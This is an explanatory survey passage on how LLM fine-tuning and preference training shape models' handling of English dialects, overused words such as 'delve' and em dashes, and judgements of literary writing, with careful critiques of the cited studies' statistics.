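In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested models at successive stages of tuning. They used transcripts of a word game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English, in which one player gave hints about a secret word without using forbidden words. The model read the conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word.

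Before tuning, accuracy was similarly low in all three varieties of English, at roughly 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Tuning improved accuracy in all three, but most in American English. Fine-tuning Mistral on example answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

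Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training changed much less. DPO significantly raised one model's score on American English, while reinforcement learning made no significant difference to another. GPT-4 made the preference judgements for three of the four chatbots in the study, so human annotators cannot have directly caused the changes in those three at that stage. The small gap before tuning is hard to interpret because a model that fails more than 90% of the time in every variety has little room to show a difference. Fine-tuning may therefore have revealed an imbalance left by pretraining.

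Starling's reward model scored statements about the United States higher than statements about 99.4% of other countries, but Ryan and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot trained with it had the same bias. A reward model's penalty on dialect might likewise have little effect on the finished chatbot. The effect could depend partly on the strength of the KL penalty and partly on how often the chatbot writes dialect during training, because a reward model can only score answers that the chatbot produces.

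Later studies have found gaps on other tasks. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested models in other varieties of English on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly in standard English. For African American and Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Some of this drop would occur with any rewording, because a model that guessed correctly the first time may guess wrong the second.

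Yang found that, in nine small models, questions in African American English reduced accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages reduced it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5, also reasoned worse in the dialect than in standard English.

Models also have trouble telling which variety they are reading, which makes it hard for them to choose to reply in it. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models conversations in nine national varieties of English, and even the best model identified only about 70% correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English 33% of the time and mistook it for American English almost as often.

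### Which variety chatbots write

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. The messages came from letters, texts and social media. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features and counted how many of those in the messages also appeared in the replies.

The replies kept 78% of the features of American English and 72% of those of British English. They kept 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English, 10% for Kenyan English, and between 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English. They also tended to drop British spelling, even when replying to British writers.

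The two high figures overstate how closely the model followed its users, because most of the features it kept were normal in both American and British English, such as the -s in "that helps". A chatbot that wrote the same standard English to everyone would also score well. Low retention isn't always a fault, since a person from Ohio answering a letter from Jamaica would not usually copy its grammar.

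Among the eight other varieties, retention was higher for those with more potential speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain this. If annotators' prejudice were the main cause, retention should be lower for the varieties that annotators look down on more, but the study did not measure annotators' attitudes to each variety.

More recent models still lean towards standard English when the preceding text is in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six instruction-tuned models on tweets in African American English. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole set of tweets, all six gave standard continuations a higher probability. When the models instead had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 chose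 standard English about 60% of the time after dialect, but Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time.

The probability result may arise partly because Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions, and text written by one language model is often easy for another to predict. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether preference training created the tendency or strengthened an existing one.

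British English is a useful comparison because it is also a prestigious standard. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, used an automatic classifier to label short answers from ten models as American or British. When the prompt specified no variety, the classifier labelled between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American. When they asked GPT-4o for British English, its share of American answers to encyclopaedic questions fell from 79% to 45%.

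Low prestige is an unlikely explanation, since few annotators would think "colour" uneducated. Frequency in the training data is a better explanation. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections they examined and in all 21 datasets for later training. In those 21 datasets, American forms made up about 76% of the words that differ between the two varieties. The share was about 81% in the datasets for preference training, reward models and safety. The counts include words wherever they appear, so they don't show whether annotators chose the American versions.

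Tuning may increase models' bias towards American English. In sentences that differed only in the regional word, all five base models gave the British version a lower probability than the American one, and the difference was larger in all five tuned versions. Fine-tuning, preference training or both could have caused the increase.

### Caricature

A chatbot asked to write in a dialect can give a worse reply than it would in standard English. Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style of each message and had native speakers rate the replies. GPT-3.5's imitations scored 9% higher for stereotyping than its ordinary replies and 6% lower for comprehension of the message. GPT-4's imitations were rated warmer and better at comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean complained of "super exaggerated Singlish", but one Nigerian speaker was glad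 that the chatbot responded "like people like me".

The models exaggerated prestigious varieties too. Stereotyping ratings were 39% higher for GPT-4's imitations of American and British English than for GPT-3.5's, and 14% higher for its imitations of the other eight varieties. GPT-4 may overdo any style that a user asks it to copy.

A model can also mistake one variety for another. Ugwuanyi describes how the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated Nigerian features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, although an educated Nigerian would not normally write an abstract that way. Newer models still caricature dialects. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers judged models' continuations of 200 texts in the dialect and flagged 35.2% of the continuations from unmodified models as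 exaggerated.

Oh and colleagues blame the limited dialect data available for training, which is often narrow in subject and exaggerated in form. They also asked linguists who were native speakers which grammatical features a chatbot should use. Depending on the variety, the linguists ruled out up to 90% of the features in the atlas, including some they considered common among speakers. Other native speakers then compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that used the features users themselves would use. They preferred the first set about 81% of the time and the second about 4% of the time. Whether speakers want replies in dialect at all is a separate question.

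Caricatured dialect makes preference data harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot offers one answer in clumsy, exaggerated dialect and another in standard English. A fluent speaker of the dialect might reject the first because it sounds fake, while another annotator might reject it because it isn't standard. Both choices give the reward model the same label, so it could learn to penalise good dialect writing along with bad. Hiring more dialect speakers would not solve this unless the answers they compared included some convincing dialect.

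### What pretraining contributes

Dialect is at a disadvantage before any annotator compares two answers. Yang measured how well nine base models predicted the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, and all nine did worse on the African American English versions. The average gap in log probability was about 0.56 per token, so a token in the dialect version received, on average, about 57% (e^(−0.56)) of the probability of a token in the standard version.

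This imbalance can persist through RLHF, since ideal training keeps the starting model's proportions when the rewards are equal. A model that rarely wrote dialect before preference training would rarely write it afterwards, even if every annotator were neutral.

One source of the imbalance is the way developers clean text from the web. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that the lists of banned words developers use to filter web pages remove a disproportionate amount of non-standard English. Yang also tested whether splitting words into tokens causes the accuracy gap between varieties, by feeding text to instruction-tuned models one character at a time. The gap did not consistently shrink, so the problem lies at least partly in what the models learned. But Yang trained no models, so the study doesn't show at which stage they learned it.

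Models also pick up associations with the people who speak a dialect. Researchers measure these by giving a model the same message in two varieties and asking it to describe the speaker. The score for a trait t is

q(t) = average of log [p(t | dialect text) / p(t | standard text)]

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the average score for negative traits in a scenario about tenants was 0.181 for Nigerian Pidgin, on a scale where zero means that the variety made no difference. A model was therefore about 20% more likely to describe Pidgin speakers negatively. Across the study's scenarios, the effect was largest for Pidgin and smallest for Nigerian Standard English. Both varieties are Nigerian, so nationality alone cannot explain the difference, but prestige could.

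The pattern extends beyond English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found negative associations with speakers of seven German dialects in every model they tested. The bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it used the dialect without naming it. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports bias against low-prestige Arabic dialects.

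*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference training changes such associations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other methods, and repeated part of the experiment with Mistral. Both models already had covert associations with African American English after pretraining, and preference training barely altered the overall pattern, whichever method or preference dataset the researchers used. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the associations even harder to change. An earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues found the strongest covert bias in models trained with RLHF, but it compared finished models that also differed in many other ways.

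Barnhart and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of preference training, but they did not vary who made the comparisons. None of the researchers traced a penalty on dialect to identified annotators.

Barnhart and colleagues also tried replacing the standard English in Anthropic's preference data with African American English, in case the models had seen too little of the dialect. The associations shifted slightly, but the overall pattern remained. But GPT-3.5 translated the text, so the models may have been learning from another caricature of the dialect.

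## Did annotators' own English give chatbots words such as "delve"?

Annotators could pass on regional vocabulary to a chatbot, as well as standard English. If a company hires many of its annotators in one region, the model could end up using their vocabulary, even if most users find it odd. The best-known suspected case is "delve", a word that ChatGPT used far more often than people did.

In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that an email from a stranger contained the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians objected. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, published some of their replies, including one that called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria and many places".

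About a week later, the journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation in a Guardian piece that Ugwuanyi quotes at length. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States, and that workers in Nigeria had helped to train chatbots. The result, he wrote, was "an AI system that writes slightly like an African".

In Hern's version of the theory, workers wrote example answers containing "delve" and the model learned to imitate them. This would happen during supervised fine-tuning. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) connected the theory to RLHF, where annotators compare answers instead of writing them. For RLHF to make a model use "delve" more, annotators would have to prefer answers containing it, not just use the word themselves.

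### Is "delve" typical of Nigerian English?

Ugwuanyi looked up "delve into" in the NOW corpus, a large collection of online news that begins in 2010. The phrase appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, and 4.7 times per million in 2023. The highest rates were in Asian countries and territories such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top, and Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence does not support Hern's claim.

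This is good evidence that "delve" is not especially Nigerian, but Hern compared Nigeria only with England and the United States. Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still use the word more than those two countries do. News is also a poor guide to business English, because journalists write for the public rather than for clients or managers. And since the corpus includes the years after ChatGPT's release, a high rate in one country may partly reflect journalists' use of chatbots. Business emails and reports from before late 2022 would be a better test.

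Two smaller checks disagree. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most varieties, and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found forms of "delve" in five of about 400,000 word pairs from the written Nigerian part of the same corpus, compared with 22 of about seven million in a sample of American English. The Nigerian rate was four times as high, but a word in the middle of a text belongs to two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after. The five Nigerian pairs may therefore come from as few as three uses, possibly by one writer.

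### The first experiment

Juzek and Ward first identified words that ChatGPT had made more common. They searched the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words whose use had spiked between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 spiking words that the model used significantly more than the human authors had.

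ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" about 183 times per million words. In four collections of mostly human writing, including Wikipedia and news, the rate was never much above three. Unless the model's training data differed greatly from all four, the model was not simply reproducing the word's frequency in that data.

Juzek and Ward tested whether annotators might have favoured these words by showing 201 people in India pairs of abstracts about the same research. ChatGPT wrote both abstracts in each pair, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174).

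In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants significantly preferred the other abstract. In the remaining pairs they had no clear preference. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, an experiment run in 2024 can't show what annotators liked in 2022, before the word had that reputation.

The experiment had two other weaknesses. Forcing words into an abstract can make it worse. For example, "surpasses" fits badly if nothing in the research surpassed anything. And with only 607 ratings, the standard error is at least two percentage points, so the experiment would probably have missed a preference of 52% or 53%.

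### The second experiment

In a follow-up, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, let a model's own habits determine the words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the tuned "Instruct" model, and had each continue the text. Each word then received a score:

score(w) = (1/1000) · 100 · (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w)

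Here f_I(w) and f_B(w) are the word's frequencies in the Instruct and base models' texts. The word's score is the percentage increase divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of about 8,300%, so its score is 8.3. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the people who wrote the abstracts. The method therefore finds words that the tuned model overuses, but it does not show that preference training caused the overuse, because the Instruct model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that fine-tuning on instructions is not known to cause such habits, but Klypa and Cherednichenko later found that fine-tuning alone can make a model's wording much more uniform.

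For the experiment, the Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or too short or that contained one of the 21 words from their first study. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and chose 30 pairs with large gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at nearly equal length. Because they had excluded "delve", the experiment tested a preference for other words that tuned models overuse.

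The 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa, came from Global South countries where English is an official language or has many speakers. Each judged 20 of the pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded 11 people who finished too few items, 158 who failed attention checks and 18 who answered too fast, leaving 213 people and 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more words such as "delve" 52.4% of the time.

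### How firm is the 52.4%?

If it is real, even a preference this small would matter, because training at a typical KL penalty can turn it into a much larger one. Juzek and Ward's main evidence for it is a chi-square test, which compares the result with a coin toss and gives a p-value below 0.01. But the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. This can make the result look more certain than it is, as in Pei and Jurgens's analysis of offensiveness.

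Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It put the preference at 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2, which looks overwhelming. However, that z-value measures the distance from zero, and a preference of zero would mean that nobody ever chose the word-rich version. Having no preference corresponds to 0.5. The standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158, so the relevant value is

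z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

This gives a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. The uncertainty may be greater than this. The model's reported variance between participants is 0.104, which with 213 people would by itself produce a standard error of about 0.022. That is larger than the 0.0158 for all sources of error together, so the published figures are not quite consistent. A slight preference is still the best estimate, but the experiment does not establish that there is one.

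The word "nuanced" complicates the result further. Participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" had. But "nuanced" had the highest score of any word, so participants should have liked it most if preference training explains the scores. That score is weakly supported, because the base model wrote "nuanced" only 0.6 times per million words, or once or twice in the whole sample.

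### Dialect or haste?

Even a clear preference for these words would not show that African English was the reason, because the experiment had no comparison group. People in London or Ohio might have chosen the versions rich in these words just as often. A study would need about 6,800 ratings from each of two such groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points, even if every rating were independent.

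Juzek and Ward leave the cause open. One possibility is that chatbots sped up a change between generations, since annotators tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Another is that annotators hurrying through unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. The experiment was poorly suited to testing this second explanation because it paid about $15 an hour and excluded people who rushed.

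Annotators may also set their own English aside at work. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators in India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries who felt bound by strict quality rules based on Western norms. They might choose whatever they think a Western client wants, which could include formal words they learned at school. One person replied to Graham that people who learn English mainly from writing use many "written-first" words. On this view, "delve" reached the chatbot as formal standard English, and the annotators were following the prevailing norm more strictly than some American readers do.

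Whatever made "delve" common in chatbot text, annotators and users can prefer different wording. Juzek and Ward point out that most criticism of "delve" came from the Global North, while much of the annotation work takes place in the Global South. A model could write exactly as its annotators prefer and still irritate many of its users. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whose English the model is supposed to write, since a Nigerian reader may find nothing wrong with the word.

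### Llama before and after a shutdown

Chooi looked for the influence of Nigerian annotators in two generations of Meta's models. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, the annotation platform of Scale AI. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months before that, and it released Llama 3.1 four months after. Chooi assumes that Nigerians helped to tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, which is plausible, though Meta has not confirmed it.

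He had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts, then compared how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared in their answers and in samples of Nigerian and American English. The Jensen-Shannon distance in the table is 0 when two texts use every word pair equally often and 1 when they have no pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
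|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Chooi reports that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, which is true only relative to American English. Tuning moved Llama 2 away from both samples, by 0.0033 from the Nigerian one and 0.0066 from the American one. The contrast between the two generations is real but tiny, and the samples differ in more than nationality. Word pairs more typical of the American sample included "I was" and "and then", which suggests that it contained more storytelling.

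The tuned Llama 2 also preferred "it is" to "it's", which Chooi connects with the formal style taught in Nigerian schools. He acknowledges that different example answers in fine-tuning could have had the same effect. His counts for "delve" do not support the theory, since the tuned Llama 3.1 used the word more often than the tuned Llama 2 (12 word pairs against seven, in samples of similar size), but he considers them too small to draw a conclusion from.

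Vocabulary can also change quickly between models from one company. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o mini, "delves" had fallen from 183 uses per million words to 23, while "underscore" had risen from 18 to 1,365. OpenAI may have intervened, or annotators may have grown tired of "delve". Nigerian English is unlikely to have changed that much in the same period.

### Em dashes

Some people also attribute chatbots' frequent use of the em dash (the long dash that sets off part of a sentence) to annotators' own English. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, tested this on a dataset of Nigerian English. Em dashes amounted to 0.022% of the word count, about a tenth of the rate a study of punctuation gives for English in general. Unless the Nigerian writers were typing hyphens instead, their English can't have been the source.

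Goedecke suspects that chatbots learned to use so many dashes from older books. Dash use in English peaked around 1860, and AI companies probably began scanning printed books for training data before GPT-4o, which used about ten times as many dashes as GPT-3.5. He calls this largely speculation, and wonders why models that learned their punctuation from such books don't sound more like *Moby-Dick*.

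Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes a different source in the training data. Much online text uses Markdown, which uses typed symbols to produce headings, lists and bold text, and dashes often separate one part from the next. Freeburg suggests that models learn to divide text this way, and that the em dash survives in ordinary prose because it is also normal punctuation. He had twelve models write essays, first freely and then with an instruction to avoid Markdown.

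| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words, writing freely | With Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Human essays | 3.23 on average | |

The instruction removed almost all headings, lists and bold text from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1 kept most of its dashes. In a further test, Freeburg told it not to use any dashes, and it still used 3.86 per 1,000 words. The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 stayed within the range of published writers.

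Freeburg argues that RLHF turned a faint tendency to use em dashes into a strong one because annotators like crisp, organised prose. But in his one direct comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version wrote none. Freeburg replies that tuning can strengthen or weaken the habit depending on the company, and concedes that this makes his account hard to disprove. Companies also differ in their training data and example answers, so comparing their models can't isolate the effect of annotators.

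OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a simpler explanation for ChatGPT's em dashes. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he told the podcaster Theo Von that his team added more because users liked them, and that there were now too many. If that is right, the habit came from users' preferences.

### Habits with other origins

Other research is mixed on which stage of training produces such habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' overuse of a rhetorical figure, in which a writer corrects a statement for emphasis, to RLHF. But its empirical support is Juzek and Ward's first study, which was inconclusive. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a sentence pattern that commercial chatbots overuse in Mandarin. Ten of twelve open models, some of them tuned with DPO, used it less than people did, so ordinary preference training does not always produce the habit.

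*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI-sounding style is generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning. An exception relevant to "delve" is scientific abstracts by OLMo models, where removing the style lowered an AI detector's hit rate by 22 points after DPO and by about 9 after fine-tuning. Preference training may therefore matter more in the kind of writing that Juzek and Ward studied, although fine-tuning also had a very large effect on abstracts in the other family of models.

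The clearest account of a chatbot's word habit comes from OpenAI, which has access to its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began often using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Uses of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

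OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" got higher scores from this reward than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model. The habit didn't come from anyone's dialect, but outsiders who saw only the finished model might have attributed it to annotators from a country where those words are common.

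Preference training may make a model use a word more often even if the word never appears in the preference data. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) studied which brands models recommend and found that DPO shifted their choices by 11 to 24 points in three open training pipelines, although the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the models judging the answers had a general taste that carried over to brands. "Delve" could have spread similarly if annotators rewarded formal, polished answers and the model already associated the word with that style. In that case, counting "delve" in the chosen and rejected answers would not reveal the cause.

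## Can annotators tell literary invention from error?

Literary writing is harder for annotators to judge than dialect or vocabulary, because an odd phrase in a poem or story may be its best feature or a mistake. Minh Hua and Rita Raley argue that preference training can't separate invention from error and therefore suppresses both. Hua works at Scale AI, through which OpenAI hired some of its annotators, and Raley is in the English department at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

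### Ovid's unicorn

Hua and Raley's main example is a 2019 text by GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. A person wrote the opening, in which a scientist discovers a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes, and the unicorns speak perfect English (reprinted in Seattle Review of Books, *AI is too good at writing*, 2019). GPT-2 continued this as a news story, in which the scientist named the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn. Hua and Raley credit GPT-2 with inventing the herd, but it was already in the prompt. GPT-2 did invent the name and the detail that each unicorn had four horns.

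In April 2026, they gave the same opening to Claude Opus 4.7, an assistant from Anthropic. It replied that the claim, "while compelling as a narrative premise, is fictional", and explained that unicorns belong to mythology.

Hua and Raley attribute this reply to a general flaw. They argue that a computer can calculate exactly how improbable a phrase is, but whether the improbability means anything depends on a reader's interpretation, which no number captures. Preference training nevertheless reduces annotators' judgements to a number. This makes one group's taste the standard for everyone, and they describe that taste as close to educated, institutional, English-speaking norms. A fabricated legal citation and an invented unicorn look the same in the scores, so training suppresses both.

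The two replies are weak evidence for this. GPT-2 was continuing a text, while Claude was answering a message that contained a news report and no instructions. Someone who sends an assistant a report of talking unicorns may want to know whether it is true. Models learn to answer messages during supervised fine-tuning, so the difference may not come from annotators' preferences. Asking Claude to continue the story would make the comparison fairer.

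### What a score can register

Some of the numbers used in training, such as the KL penalty, depend only on probability. The KL penalty would treat a unicorn and a false citation alike if the starting model gave them equally low probabilities. A reward model, by contrast, scores the answer together with the prompt, so it can learn to reward made-up animals in stories and reject made-up cases in legal research if annotators do.

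Hua and Raley anticipate this reply. They argue that a judge trained on past judgements can rate a new text only against what it already knows, so it will miss writing that changes people's taste. That is plausible, but much narrower than the claim about citations and unicorns. Human readers also have this problem. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students judged thirteen unsigned poems. They responded coolly to a sonnet by John Donne, and one student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

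The taste that training spreads may not be the annotators' own. Coyne points out that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's annotators and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". If an annotator was unsure whether a strange line in a poem was a fault, the researchers could have decided.

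A reward model could learn to score literary invention highly if the people whose judgements train it recognised and valued invention. Literary theorists use the term foregrounding for language that draws attention to itself for a purpose, and readers have to see that purpose to tell foregrounding from a mistake. Hua and Raley mention Georges Perec's novel *La Disparition*, which never uses the letter e. A reader who doesn't know the rule may just find some of the wording strained.

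A direct test would show annotators three versions of a line such as Cummings's "pretty how town": the original, a corrected version and one with an accidental error. Annotators who can tell invention from error should prefer them in that order. Researchers have mostly compared whole texts instead, which shows what readers like but not always why they like it.

### Readers with little experience of poetry

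In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, then guessed which were which. They did slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, people rated poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, originality and wit, and tended to rate ChatGPT's higher.

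When explaining their guesses, participants wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about ChatGPT's. Some readers probably mistook literary difficulty for a fault. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and the same may well be true of annotators hired for general work. However, participants with more experience of poetry did no better at guessing.

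Davis argues the two kinds of poem were easy to tell apart. His simple rule counts a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB, and it classifies about 88% of the poems correctly. He thinks participants had the wrong idea of what ChatGPT's poetry is like. He agrees with Porter and Machery that people preferred it because it was easier to understand, and says such a preference can be reasonable. He also thinks more accessible poets, such as Longfellow or Robert Frost, might have done better against ChatGPT.

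That experiment compared humans with a chatbot, so it can't show which of a model's own poems annotators would choose. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, came closer to testing this by comparing four-line poems from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions. The poems were about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. In separate tasks, people chose the more original poem of a pair, the more pleasant one, or the one they preferred.

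The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Its winning poem about coffee included the line "Stimulate; neurotransmitters go insane", while a tuned model's began "Rich aroma fills the air". The preference ranking had a correlation of 0.34 with the pleasantness ranking and −0.08 with the originality ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

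People could therefore recognise originality, but they did not clearly prefer or avoid original poems. The study was small, with 15 poems on each topic and about eight comparisons per poem in each task, so −0.08 cannot be distinguished from zero. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, although one of them came first on its topic. Training on these people's preferences would have favoured pleasant poems and preserved originality only in poems that were also pleasant.

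### Trained writers and general readers

Readers with literary training can have the opposite preference. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each received 20 samples of the author's work and a description of the style.

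The trained writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In a second round, the AI passages came from copies of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Readers and AI passages | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
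|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted chatbots | 27% | 29% |
| General readers, prompted chatbots | 57% | 51% |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 74% |
| General readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 70% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted chatbots are calculated from odds ratios, such as 0.13 for the trained writers' judgements of quality. These ratios divide the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds, which gives

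(p / (1 − p))²

where p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The squaring makes the preferences look larger than they were. An odds ratio of 0.13 sounds like a preference of nearly eight to one for human writing, but the trained writers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

Even so, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written, so the choice of annotators can matter a great deal for literary prose. If the general readers' 57% preference applied to two styles that a model used equally often, training at β = 0.1 would raise the favoured style's share to about 95%. Training on the trained writers' preferences would push the model toward the other style.

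But the general readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 for judgements of quality, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The trained writers may have agreed partly because they had learned similar tastes on similar courses. They were also comparing chatbots' writing with their peers' writing.

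The trained writers objected partly to predictable language. They were less likely to choose a prompted chatbot's passage if an AI detector rated it as very likely machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The detector flagged 97% of the AI passages before the model was fine-tuned and only 3% afterward, and the writers slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones. GPT-4o could therefore still learn distinctive literary styles after its preference training, at a median cost of $81 per author.

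Other studies show a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two earlier studies in which average readers rated AI writing above human writing, and two in which literary experts did not. It also groups readers by which features of a text predicted their ratings. One group, made up mostly of lay readers, valued varied vocabulary and complex sentences as well as readability. Lay readers may therefore enjoy elaborate prose as long as they can follow it.

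Professional writers also edit out some departures from plain prose. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) sorted their edits of AI-written text into seven categories, including cliché, unnecessary exposition and purple prose. Purple prose is writing so ornate that it distracts from the story, and the writers often replaced it with something more direct. A model trained on such edits might use fewer clichés but also fewer extravagant phrases, including some that a novelist would have kept.

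### How well reward models predict literary preferences

A difference in taste between groups affects RLHF only if a reward model can learn it. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets, four of them judged by experts. Leading language models did little better than chance as judges, and did especially badly when one text was human-written and the other AI-written. One model rated its own paragraph above a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. Its explanation described its own writing as "tighter and more focused" and Ernaux's as fragmented, which looks very much like treating a literary style as a defect.

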